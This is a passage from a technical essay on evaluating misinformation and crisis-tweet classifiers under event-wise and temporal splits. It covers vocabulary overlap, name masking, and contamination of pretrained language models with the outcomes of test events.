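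Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* to explain why their models were about 85% accurate on Twitter15 but had a macro-F1 below 40 on PHEME. One possible reason was that PHEME's replies contain weaker hints. The word "fake", for instance, appears with 14.1% of the claims in Twitter15 but only 2.2% in PHEME. Another was that they had followed earlier work in splitting Twitter15 at random and PHEME by event. When they split PHEME at random as well, the macro-F1 of their best model rose from 39.5 to 77.4, a difference of 37.9 points, although the text of the paper gives 37.5. The nine models in their event-wise table, including three from earlier work, scored between 34.9 and 39.5, a range about one-eighth as large as the difference between the two splits.

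Lee, Li and colleagues (2021) report a similar gap in *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* for a model that learns to detect rumours, clickbait, fake news and political bias together. Its accuracy at telling true PHEME rumours from false ones was 92.9% in the ordinary test and 64.7% in the leave-one-event-out test, and its macro-F1 fell from 92.5 to 44.7. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the researchers retrained the shared part of the model without any rumour data for the second one. The 64.7% appears to be an average over events. If so, it is well above the 48% that always answering "true" would score.

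### Why PHEME falls less than Twitter15

In Wu and Hooi's experiment, separating events lowered the best accuracy by 46 points on Twitter15 and 26 on PHEME. The drop was larger on Twitter15 because its scores with events mixed were much higher. With events separated, the best scores on the two collections were almost the same, 42.8% and 43.4%, so the smaller drop on PHEME doesn't mean the models were better at judging new events there.

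Wu and Hooi attribute this to the labelling. Recognising the event usually reveals the label in Twitter15, but less often in PHEME, where one event contains many stories. A classifier can still gain by recognising the story, which would explain why scores on PHEME fall as much as they do.

The choice of sample probably also affects the size of the drop. Wu and Hooi used 973 PHEME threads, while Khoo and colleagues used all 1,972 rumours about the five largest events. A larger sample has more posts per story, so under a random split a test post is more likely to share its story with a training post. That may be one reason why Khoo and colleagues found a larger drop on PHEME. They also used three labels instead of four and measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy, so the two drops are not directly comparable. Wu and Hooi's finding that scores fall less on PHEME applies to their experiment and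 is not necessarily a fixed property of the dataset.

### A new event or a new language

Scores fall much less on some other tasks. Vitiugin and Castillo (2022), in *Cross-Lingual Query-Based Summarization of Crisis-Related Social Media*, trained classifiers to pick out tweets with useful facts about a disaster. They collected tweets in ten languages about five disasters: bushfires in Australia, earthquakes near Fukushima and Zagreb, a storm in Spain and France, and a volcanic eruption in the Philippines.

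In the language test, classifiers were trained on all but one of the languages for a disaster and tested on the remaining language. In the event test, they were trained on four disasters in all languages and tested on the fifth. The table gives F1 weighted by how common each label is, averaged over the five disasters.

| Classifier | New language, same event | New event |
|---|---|---|
| Their own model | 92.5 | 89.4 |
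| Support vector machine on sentence embeddings | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| CrisisBERT | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Classifier using an external knowledge base | 67.5 | 83.9 |

For four of the five classifiers, a new event was harder than a new language. Vitiugin and Castillo conclude that the models learn the places, damage and needs of a particular disaster, which stay the same across languages. They write that the pattern holds across all methods, but the classifier in the last row is an exception. It did very badly on new languages for the storm and the Zagreb earthquake, two of the smaller sets, probably because it had too little training data. For the storm, the language test left fewer than 2,000 tweets for training, compared with about 29,000 in the event test. This difference makes the other four results more convincing, because those classifiers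 did worse on new events despite the larger training sets.

The losses are still only 2 to 6 points, and the classifiers remain useful. Labelling every tweet "not informative" would give an average accuracy of 76% over the five disasters, while the researchers' own model reached 90.7% on new disasters. The losses are probably small because the label depends on the kind of statement a tweet makes. A count of injured people is informative in any earthquake, but the wording of "the gunman is Dan Reyes" doesn't show whether the claim is true.

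### Large language models

A large language model prompted without labelled examples from the dataset cannot learn event shortcuts from a training set, so a random split gives it no advantage over an event-wise one. Its scores can still vary a lot between events. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) includes a test with basic prompts on the five largest PHEME events. The first two columns below come from the paper. Macro recall is their average, and accuracy is calculated from them and the number of rumours and non-rumours in each event.

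| Event | Rumours recognised | Non-rumours recognised | Macro recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Charlie Hebdo* | 15.5% | 83.2% | 49% | 68% |
| Ferguson | 41.6% | 89.8% | 66% | 78% |
| Germanwings | 23.1% | 91.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Ottawa | 16.8% | 87.6% | 52% | 50% |
| Sydney | 33.1% | 78.3% | 56% | 59% |

Accuracy ranges over 28 points although no training took place, so some of the variation in a leave-one-event-out test does not come from what the classifier learned from the other events. Much of the variation comes from each event's mix of labels. *Charlie Hebdo* has the second-highest accuracy because most of its threads are non-rumours, but its macro recall is no better than chance.

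Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments*, tested methods that do learn from labelled posts under four kinds of shift:

- **New events:** train on Sydney, *Charlie Hebdo* and Germanwings, and test on Ferguson and the Prince and Ebola rumours.
- **New platform:** train on Twitter and test on Reddit.
- **New dataset:** train on PHEME and test on Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined.
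- **Later posts:** test on the last 300 posts of that combined collection.

Their own method keeps a small language model, GPT-2, unchanged and trains extra components that feed it the post and the changing sentiment of the replies. Of the methods that need training, it did best under these shifts, followed by a model based on emotions in the post and its replies, and then BiGCN, which follows how a post spreads. On the random split of PHEME, BiGCN had beaten the emotion model, with a macro-F1 of 0.707 against 0.611, so a researcher who relied on that split would have picked the worse of the two for new events.

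The shifts barely affected a method that gives GPT-3.5 similar labelled posts as examples, without any training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of fine-tuning, but the method's score also had less room to fall, since it was only 0.601 on the random split of PHEME. In their event test, every training event happened after every test event. The test therefore shows how the methods handle different events, but in the reverse of the order a newsroom would meet them.

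*LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) avoids this by training on PHEME and other Twitter data from before COVID-19 and testing on rumours about the pandemic, so the test topic is both new and later than the training data. Its method trains a small program to decide when a language model has enough posts to judge a rumour, and the paper reports that this method generalised better than earlier ones.

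High scores on "unseen" events are hard to interpret without knowing what data the model received. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) combines a large language model with a small one and reports accuracies of 82% to 87% on five new PHEME events. The method also updates the large model with recent information and labelled samples for each new event. This is sensible for a system running while news is breaking, but it is an easier test than leave-one-event-out, where the classifier gets no labels from the test event.

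Event labels can also be useful during training. Rafiuddin and Sen (2026), in *C³T*, predict the sentiment of replies in rumour threads and add a penalty to the training loss. For each training event, they measure how much the error would change if the classifier's outputs were scaled slightly up or down, then square these changes and add them up. The penalty is zero only when the same scaling suits every event, so it discourages the classifier from relying on features that work in one event and fail in another. They report that their model outperforms text-only, graph-based and temporal models on unseen events. However, the penalty can only compare training events, and PHEME has at most eight of those once one is held out.

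## When unseen events share vocabulary with the training data

An event-wise split puts different events in the training and test sets, but the two sets can still share vocabulary. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on tweets about several earthquakes, to pick out reports of damage, and tests it on a later earthquake. The place names are new, but people write about rubble, aftershocks and collapsed buildings after every earthquake. A classifier that labels every tweet containing the word "collapsed" as a damage report could score well on this test. It would do badly after a chemical spill, where reports of damage use other words. The score on the held-out earthquake is a valid measure of performance only on new events that people describe in familiar words.

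Shared words can also lower a score if they come with a different label in the new events. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often Weibo news items mentioning a given name were fake, before and during 2018.

| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Fake | Items, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
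| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |

A classifier that learned to call every item about Trump real would have been correct on 28 of the 29 early items but only a third of the later ones. The early figure for Messi rests on eight items, and Zhu and colleagues chose these names as examples, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are. But Hong Kong and Nanjing appear in many more items, and the labels on those items changed just as sharply in the other direction.

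### Measuring vocabulary overlap

Vocabulary overlap is the share of distinct words that the training and test data have in common. Let V_train and V_test be the two sets of distinct words. The two usual measures are

intersection-over-union = |V_train ∩ V_test| / |V_train ∪ V_test|

and

Dice coefficient = 2 |V_train ∩ V_test| / (|V_train| + |V_test|).

Both run from 0, when the sets share no words, to 1, when they are identical. Intersection-over-union is also known as Jaccard similarity.

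In this invented example, two earthquakes have two posts each. The training posts are "Bridge collapsed in Arlen after quake" and "Pray for Arlen". The test posts are "School collapsed in Mirov after quake" and "Pray for Mirov". Each pair has eight distinct words, and six of them ("collapsed", "in", "after", "quake", "pray" and "for") appear in both pairs. The union has ten words, so intersection-over-union is 6/10 = 0.60. The Dice coefficient is 12/16 = 0.75.

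Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), where IoU is intersection-over-union, so the two measures always rank splits in the same order and reporting one is enough. The higher Dice value comes from this formula and doesn't mean that Dice detects more overlap. The choice of words to count makes more difference. If the researcher leaves out "in", "after" and "for", which aren't specific to earthquakes, IoU falls to 3/7, or 0.43.

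Intersection-over-union also depends on the relative sizes of the two vocabularies. If a test set has 200 distinct words and all of them are among the 1,000 in the training set, the score is only 0.20, although the test set contains no new words. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), which compares English translations of Buddhist scriptures, therefore also reports the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary, or 1 in this example. Training sets are usually several times as large as test sets, so a low intersection-over-union is normal, and comparing it between collections of different sizes can mislead.

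### Does overlap explain accuracy?

Mu, Song and colleagues measured overlap for the same random, forward and backward splits they used to test BERT. The table gives intersection-over-union as a percentage.

| | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Twitter16 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Weibo16 | 28.4 | 23.5 | 22.3 |
| Weibo20 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Sun-MM | 23.5 | 14.0 | 13.4 |

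On every collection, the random split has the most overlap and the highest accuracy. Across all 15 splits, the correlation between overlap and BERT's accuracy is 0.865. Mu, Song and colleagues conclude that classifiers do better when the training and test texts are more alike.

They also report Dice coefficients, but these cannot come from the same vocabularies as the intersection-over-union values. For Sun-MM, the forward split has the higher intersection-over-union (14.0 against 13.4) but the lower Dice coefficient (16.6 against 17.3), although the two measures always rank splits in the same order when computed from the same vocabularies. This error doesn't affect the correlation of 0.865, which uses intersection-over-union.

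A more serious concern is that the correlation pools collections with different numbers of labels. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy on Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have four labels, and about 50% on the other three, which have two. Those three are also larger, and the posts in the two Weibo collections are about five times as long, which tends to raise overlap. These differences could have produced a high correlation even if overlap had no effect on accuracy.

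That is not the whole explanation, because the correlation is 0.95 within the four-label collections and 0.75 within the two-label ones. But both figures depend heavily on the random splits. Without them, the correlation is −0.41 across the four remaining four-label splits and 0.59 across the six two-label splits, and with so few splits, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the evidence for a link therefore comes from the contrast between random and temporal splits. Because a random split also puts the same events, near-duplicates and months in both the training and test data, the correlation cannot separate their effects from the effect of shared words.

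On Weibo20, vocabulary overlap clearly does not explain accuracy. The forward and backward splits have nearly equal overlap, at 20.9 and 21.8, but BERT's accuracy is 73.8% on the forward split and 89.8% on the backward one. Mu, Song and colleagues found an even larger mismatch with a classifier that read only the comments under each post. On Weibo16, the comments had an overlap of 26.2 under the forward split and 25.4 under the backward one, but accuracy was 93.8% and 73.0%. On Weibo20, the backward split had the lowest overlap of the three splits, at 24.8, and the highest accuracy, at 94.4%.

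Overlap is a poor predictor in these cases partly because it ignores labels. It counts "Trump" as a shared word even if the name goes with different labels in the two periods. It also counts each distinct word once, so a word in a thousand posts has the same weight as a word in a single post. Low overlap suggests that a classifier will encounter many new words, but the shared words may not help it even when overlap is high.

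### Crises of the same type and of different types

If shared vocabulary helps a classifier on new events, training on floods should prepare it better for another flood than for an earthquake. Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016) tested this in *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, using tweets about five earthquakes and six floods. They trained a random forest on single words and two-word phrases to sort tweets by type of information, such as damage, donations and sympathy. The test set for each crisis was a fixed 30% of its tweets. The table shows some results from training on one other crisis.

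| Training crisis | Test crisis | Type | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland floods | Alberta floods | same | 0.61 |
| Philippines floods | Manila floods | same | 0.60 |
| Italy earthquake | Costa Rica earthquake | same | 0.57 |
| Colorado floods | Sardinia floods | same | 0.29 |
| Bohol earthquake | Nepal earthquake | same | 0.15 |
| Sardinia floods | Italy earthquake | different | 0.46 |
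| Nepal earthquake | Manila floods | different | 0.27 |
| Bohol earthquake | Philippines floods | different | 0.26 |
| Manila floods | Nepal earthquake | different | 0.25 |

Imran and colleagues report an average of 0.47 over the ten pairs of crises of the same type that they tried, and 0.31 over the four pairs of different types. They conclude that labelled tweets from past crises are generally useful if the new crisis is of the same type and the language is the same.

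The effects of event type and language are hard to separate here. A classifier trained on tweets from Colorado's floods did poorly on those from Sardinia's, probably because most of the Colorado tweets were in English and most of the Sardinian ones in Italian. Training on Sardinia's floods worked better for an earthquake in Italy, where 90% of the tweets were in Italian. The two floods in the Philippines share a country and a mixture of Tagalog and English as well as a type, all of which help a classifier that matches words.

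The Nepal earthquake is the main counterexample. Training on the Bohol earthquake gave an F-measure of only 0.15 on Nepal, although most tweets about both were in English. Training on all four earlier earthquakes also gave 0.15, while training on the Manila floods gave 0.25. Adding 70% of Nepal's own labelled tweets to the training data raised the F-measure to 0.86, so the tweets were not especially hard to classify. One possible cause is a difference in labelling. Volunteers labelled some of the data while the crises were under way, and paid workers labelled the rest. Nepal is the only one of the eleven crises from after 2013, so its labels may come from a different group of people than the others. Imran and colleagues did not test this.

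The COVID-19 pandemic is a similar case. In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) trained on 51 events from TREC-IS, a collection of crisis tweets labeled with up to 25 types of information, and tested on 21 others. COVID events had the lowest scores of any event type in the test set under both classifiers, even though the training data included three other COVID events. They suggest that the pandemic looked too different from one region to another.

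Accuracy can vary widely even between hurricanes in the same country. In *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift*, Krishnan, Purohit and Rangwala (2020) trained classifiers on tweets about Hurricane Harvey to recognise tweets that describe an action, such as a rescue. Their final model was 78% accurate on Hurricane Florence and 64% on Hurricane Irma, where guessing would give 50%. Irma struck in the same year as Harvey and Florence a year later, so the gap in time doesn't explain the lower accuracy on Irma.

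A pretrained language model might depend less on the type of crisis. Wang, Nulty and Lillis (2021), in *Crisis Domain Adaptation Using Sequence-to-sequence Transformers*, fine-tuned one such model, T5, on about 10,000 tweets from each of six crises. The task was to decide whether a tweet was about the crisis, and guessing would again give 50%.

| Training crises | Test crisis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
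| Alberta floods | Queensland floods | 95.5% |
| Boston bombing and Texas explosion | Queensland floods | 83.8% |
| Texas explosion | Boston bombing | 72.7% |
| Hurricane Sandy and Oklahoma tornado | Boston bombing | 75.7% |
| Alberta and Queensland floods | Boston bombing | 51.2% |

After training only on floods, the model could not recognise tweets about the bombing at all. Vocabulary nearly determines the label in this task, because a tweet about a flood will usually contain words like "flood", "water" or "river" and an unrelated tweet usually won't. The 95.5% score on an unseen event is therefore impressive, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another kind of crisis. Training on the hurricane and tornado gave slightly better results on the bombing than training on the explosion, but it also used about twice as many tweets.

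Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with a simple change: they added a question to each tweet that named the crisis and asked whether the tweet was relevant to it. With the five other crises as training data, this raised accuracy on the Boston bombing from 70.2% to 88.0%. The name probably helped the model identify relevant words, so it relied less on the words of earlier crises.

### Replacing names with placeholders

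Entity masking replaces the most event-specific words, the names of people, places and organisations, with neutral placeholders. For example, "Bridge collapsed in Arlen" becomes "Bridge collapsed in [PLACE]", so the classifier can't learn to associate Arlen with damage.

Seeberger and Riedhammer applied it to TREC-IS in three steps:

1. They replaced names in the tweets with placeholders for their kind, and did the same with dates, numbers, hashtags and links.
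2. They continued BERT's pretraining on these tweets, by hiding some of the text and training the model to fill it in. They selected half of the placeholders for this exercise but only a tenth of the ordinary word pieces, so that the model would learn what people write around names during a disaster.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the labels.

For comparison, they continued BERT's pretraining in the ordinary way, with the names left in. To measure performance on familiar events, they tested on a random tenth of the tweets from the training events. The scores are macro-F1 over the 25 types of information.

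| Classifier | Familiar events | New events | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.499 | 0.201 | 0.298 |
| BERT | 0.531 | 0.269 | 0.262 |
| BERT with ordinary further pretraining | 0.551 | 0.245 | 0.306 |
| BERT with entity-masked pretraining | 0.481 | 0.307 | 0.174 |

Ordinary further pretraining made BERT better on familiar events and worse on new ones, which suggests it learned more about the particular events in the training data. Compared with ordinary further pretraining, entity masking lowered the score on familiar events from 0.551 to 0.481 and raised it on new events from 0.245 to 0.307. A researcher who tested only on familiar events would have ranked the four classifiers almost entirely in the wrong order and rejected the one that did best on new events.

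The gain over plain BERT is smaller, at 0.038, and most of it depends on the extra pretraining. With placeholders in the text but no further pretraining, BERT scored 0.276 on new events, barely above the 0.269 it scored with the names left in. The placeholders were new to BERT, so it may have needed the extra pretraining to use them. For the four broad categories that group the 25 types, masking made no difference on new events. The program that found the names had an F1 of only 0.692 on 300 tweets that the researchers checked by hand.

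In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) hid each name, number and hashtag with a probability of 80% during training and left the test tweets unchanged. They used three collections of crisis tweets and split each by date so that no event was in both training and test. Compared with plain BERT, hiding these words raised macro-F1 on new events by 0.5, 2.5 and 2.2 points. It beat most of the more complicated methods they tried, but not their own, which gained 2.1 to 4.4 points.

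Their own method combines masking with an idea that Zhu and colleagues had used for fake news. Zhu and colleagues trained two models side by side, one that saw only the names in a news item and one that read the whole text. During training, they combined the two outputs as

ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E),

where r_P is the output of the model that reads everything, r_E is the output of the model that sees only names, α sets their relative weight and σ turns the sum into a probability. Whatever the names predict, the names-only model already supplies, so the other model has less reason to learn it. At test time they discarded the names-only model. On items from 2018, this raised the macro-F1 of five fake news detectors by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on an English collection. Those are modest gains for data in which the labels attached to some names had reversed, probably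 because most items don't depend on such a name.

Masking names doesn't reduce vocabulary overlap. In the two-earthquake example, replacing "Arlen" and "Mirov" with the same placeholder turns two different words into one shared word, which raises intersection-over-union from 0.60 to 0.78 (7/9). Masking can help with new events because it removes names whose link to a label may not last. But it leaves "collapsed" and "quake" in place, so a classifier given masked text can still rely on earthquake vocabulary.

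### Checks for shared vocabulary

The easiest check is to run a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses which words a text contains but not their order. If it scores about as well as the main classifier on unseen events, matching words is enough to reach that score. On TREC-IS, logistic regression was 3 points behind BERT on familiar events but 7 points behind on new ones, so BERT had learned more than which words go with which label.

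Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, used such a baseline to examine a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from other outlets. After Verma removed the Reuters name, duplicate articles and topic labels, a linear classifier still reached an F1 of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights only lowered this to 0.93. The classifier was relying on style differences spread across the whole vocabulary, which masking names would not remove.

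A good bag-of-words score on unseen topics does not guarantee that a more capable model will hold up as well. Verma trained the linear classifier and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on some topics and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points for the linear classifier and 12.9 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT had scored higher than the linear classifier under a random split, with an F1 of 0.999.

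Another check is to score test texts separately by their overlap with the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives a suitable measure in its analysis of classifiers that detect harmful prompts. For each test text t, it takes the highest Jaccard similarity to any training text,

similarity(t) = maxⱼ Jaccard(t, trainⱼ),

and then groups the test texts into bands from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For one pair of collections, 43% of the test prompts fell into the lowest band. A researcher can then compare accuracy across the bands.

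In the event-wise split of the twelve invented posts, "Police confirm two dead in Oakley" has a similarity of 0.33, because it and the post about people hurt in Velden share three of their nine distinct words. The post that begins "Share this: Dan Reyes" has 0.17, and the two that the crude classifier had no basis for labelling have 0. All of the classifier's success came from stock phrases, which an overall score would not show. In real data, differences between similarity bands are harder to interpret, because texts full of stock phrases may simply be easier to classify. Comparing several classifiers on the same bands helps show which depends most on familiar wording.

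A stricter check than leave-one-event-out holds out a whole type of event, so a classifier tested on floods has never trained on any flood. Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017) did this in *i have a feeling trump will win*, using ten types of contest, from the Oscars to the Rugby World Cup. Their classifier decides whether a tweet predicts that a particular person or team will win.

| Held-out type | F1, type in training | F1, type held out |
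|---|---|---|
| Indian elections | 60.3 | 39.0 |
| US presidential primaries | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| Football World Cup | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Oscars | 69.5 | 63.8 |
| US presidential election | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Rugby World Cup | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Cricket World Cup | 61.9 | 66.8 |

The average fall over all ten types was about 6 points, and three types did not fall. With only 44 to 117 test tweets per type, most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The small average fall still makes sense, because the classifier had replaced contestants' names with tags for the person in question and their opponents, and phrases such as "is going to win" mean the same in rugby as at the Oscars. Holding out a type also does little if a closely related type remains in the training data. This may be why the score for the US presidential election held up, since the primaries, with some of the same candidates,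 were still in the training data.

Holding out types can also change the mix of labels in the test set. In Verma's test on new topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but it was 0.943 when Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original proportion of fake ones. Most of the drop therefore came from the changed proportion of fake articles rather than the new topics. Researchers who hold out a type should report the score with and without this correction.

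The researcher can also mask words in the test texts and measure how far the score falls. If masking names lowers it, the classifier was using names that recur across events, such as those of politicians or agencies. If masking names has no effect but masking words like "flood" and "river" does, the classifier was relying on words associated with the type of event. Placeholders may lower the score simply because the classifier never saw them in training, so a better test is to replace each name with another real name of the same kind, or to train a second classifier on masked texts. Replacing names is also one way to test whether a pretrained model has memorized an event, which is a separate problem.

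### When shared vocabulary is legitimate

One possible objection is that these checks penalise a classifier for learning useful associations. People will use the word "collapsed" after the next earthquake too, so a classifier should associate it with damage. Removing such words from the test would make classification harder than it is in real use.

The objection is right about many words. Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, distinguish between features that matter in only one event and those that matter in general. If an earthquake has its epicentre in Monroe, tweets that mention the town may well be urgent, but its name won't help in the next earthquake, while the severity of the earthquake and the number of casualties will still matter.

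Their experiments also show that removing too much event information can hurt performance. They trained a classifier to pick out urgent tweets and penalised it whenever its internal representation made it easy to tell which event a tweet came from. When they trained and tested within one type of disaster at a time, the penalty raised the F1 for urgent tweets on unseen floods from 0.33 to 0.42. When they mixed floods and typhoons, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.52. One likely reason is that words for wind and water help to identify the event in mixed data, so the penalty discourages the model from using them even though they are useful for judging urgency.

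Shared vocabulary is legitimate if it will recur in future events and go with the same label there. "Collapsed" probably meets both conditions for damage reports after earthquakes. "Trump" met only the first in the Weibo data. Researchers can partly check the second condition before testing by seeing whether a word goes with the same label in each training event. A word that predicts damage in all of five earthquakes is more likely to predict it in a new one than a word that predicts it in one earthquake and is absent from the other four.

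Whether the first condition holds depends on which events the classifier will be used on. A flood agency can reasonably test on unseen floods and count every correct answer, including those based on flood vocabulary. A national emergency service that also handles bombings and epidemics needs the score on unseen types too, and it can weight the two scores by how often it expects familiar and unfamiliar types. If a classifier is 90% accurate on new events of familiar types and 60% accurate on unfamiliar types, and one event in five is of an unfamiliar type, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. This average could still be a poor guide to whether the service should rely on the classifier, because the service may need help most in an unfamiliar crisis.

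## When a pretrained model has already read about the test events

The splits described so far control which labelled texts a classifier trains on, but not the text used to pretrain a language model, which usually includes a large part of the public web. Suppose a researcher trains a rumour classifier on the four earliest of PHEME's large events and tests it on the last, the Germanwings crash of March 2015. This split is both temporal and event-wise, because the test posts are about a new event and are later than nearly all the labelled training posts. But if the researcher starts from a language model with a training cutoff in 2025, its pretraining data probably contains ten years of articles about the crash, including the investigators' finding that the co-pilot caused it deliberately.

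Mu and colleagues raised the possibility that BERT had already read about the test events, but their results are weak evidence for it. When tested on later posts, BERT beat logistic regression on PHEME and Weibo but not on Twitter16, and it won on Twitter15 only when the temporal split was stratified by class. The concern is more serious for current models, which train on far more text, much of it newer than these datasets.

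Information about a test post, such as the invented one that names Dan Reyes as the Oakley gunman, can reach a classifier in three ways. The model may have read the post itself in pretraining, perhaps on a fact-checker's page with the verdict beside it. It may have read only a news report that somebody else had confessed, which reveals the outcome. Or it may have read neither, but the system finds the news report by searching the web before answering.

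Removing copies of the test posts from the pretraining data would still leave news reports about the same events. Testing only on events after the training cutoff keeps both the posts and the reports out of pretraining, but a model with web search can still find the reports at test time.

### Hiding the names in 2,554 claims

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, separately measured how much a model depends on remembered outcomes and how much it gains from later evidence. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. Many of the claims are about the events of 2020.

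To test memory, they asked Qwen3-14B, a language model trained well after 2020, whether each claim was true or false, without showing it any evidence. They then replaced the names in the claims with placeholders, much as Seeberger and Riedhammer did with crisis tweets, and asked again. The name-detection program found no names in 241 of the 2,795 claims, leaving 2,554.

| | Names shown | Names masked |
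|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |
| Recall on supported (true) claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on refuted (false) claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Masking the names lowered accuracy by only 3 points, although the model recognised less than a third as many true claims as before. It classified about 238 fewer true claims correctly, but about 158 more false claims correctly, which offset most of the loss. The masked model was no more accurate than a program that always answers "false", which would score 0.679 because 68% of the claims are false. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the names hardly mattered.

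Masking a name also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. To separate the two effects, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. They also tested phi-4, a second recent model.

| Model | Recall on true claims, names shown | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| phi-4 | 0.277 | 0.039 |
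| GPT-2-XL (text up to 2017) | 0.394 | 0.686 |

Masking made both recent models answer "false" more often and GPT-2-XL answer "true" more often. Lu and Setiawan reason that a loss of information should have caused a fall in GPT-2-XL too, so they attribute most of the fall in Qwen3-14B to remembered outcomes.

### What masking removes besides memory

That conclusion is probably too strong. One of their own examples is the claim that Russia has developed a vaccine to fight COVID-19. The program wrongly labeled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked claim was about a vaccine to fight [PERSON]. The model's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable because the masked claim makes no sense. In another example, the masked claim is that an unnamed rapper is running for president of an unnamed country, and "false" is a reasonable guess there too.

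Names also let a model draw on knowledge that was available before the claim was made. Anyone who knows Barron Trump's age can reject the claim that he is running for the US Senate in 2028, because he will be too young. Masking his name prevents this inference, even though it requires no hindsight. The test therefore measures how much the model depends on names, and memory of outcomes is only one reason for that dependence.

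GPT-2-XL is a weak control for this purpose. It is about a tenth the size of Qwen3-14B, and its accuracy with the names shown was 0.606, below the 0.679 from always answering "false". Because it could hardly judge the original claims, hiding the names could do little to lower its accuracy.

Lu and Setiawan also found that masking the names lowered Qwen3-14B's average probability for "true" by 0.279 on true claims and by 0.089 on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's changed by almost the same amount on both. They argue that a general drift towards "false" would affect both kinds of claim equally. But Qwen3-14B already rejected 85% of the false claims with the names shown, so its probabilities for those had much less room to fall.

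A better test would change the names but keep the claim intact. In *LiveFact*, a fake-news benchmark that supplies evidence with each claim, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace real names with invented ones in the claim, the evidence and the background text together. Nothing needed to judge the claim is lost, so a model that relies on the evidence should give the same answer. The researchers multiply the share of answers that change by the fall in the score, and treat a high result as a sign of memorisation.

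Even if a model remembers an outcome, the memory may not affect its prediction. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests the two separately for share prices. It models the contamination of a forecast as

γ · L · ε,

where L is the probability that the model absorbed the outcome in training, γ is how strongly such memories influence its forecasts, and ε is the part of the outcome that was unpredictable at the time. The product is zero if either L or γ is zero. For a rumour classifier, asking the model directly what happened at an event would give a rough estimate of L, but the researcher would still need to check whether the classifier does better on the events it remembers.

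Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove outcome information from a classifier. They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, compressed to a few numbers. They measured leakage as the gain in R² from adding these numbers to the evidence when predicting a written summary of the outcome. Compressing to two numbers instead of eight cut leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 and macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.577. Compressing to one number cut them further, to 0.029 and 0.512. Penalising the classifier for carrying outcome information removed less leakage per point of macro-F1 lost than compression did. Some of the measured leakage is just the label, because 41% of the summaries contained verdict words or negations.

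### Evidence from after the claim

Many fact-checking systems read web pages before they answer. AVeriTeC supplies such pages for each claim but does not record their publication dates, so Lu and Setiawan recovered what dates they could from web addresses and page metadata. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, 40% had a reliable date, another 40% had only the date on which a web archive saved the page, and 19% had no date. Lu and Setiawan kept a piece of evidence only if they could show that it existed by the date of the claim. An archive copy could show this only if it was saved before the claim.

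They then gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim, first from the dated set and then from the full set. The table shows its accuracy.

| Claims | Number | Evidence available at claim time | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 |
| Some evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 |

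The full set raises accuracy by about 6 points overall, but the claims in the first row have no evidence without it. Lu and Setiawan therefore take the 3-point gain in the second row as the upper limit on what hindsight contributes.

This limit seems too low. If the evidence for the other 1,361 claims appeared later, their entire 9-point gain came from information nobody had at the time. If it existed earlier but had no usable date, that gain did not come from hindsight. Only 8% of the evidence in the full condition had a reliable date after the claim, while 60% had only a late archive date or none. Hindsight could therefore account for anything up to the full 6 points, and only better dates would narrow the range.

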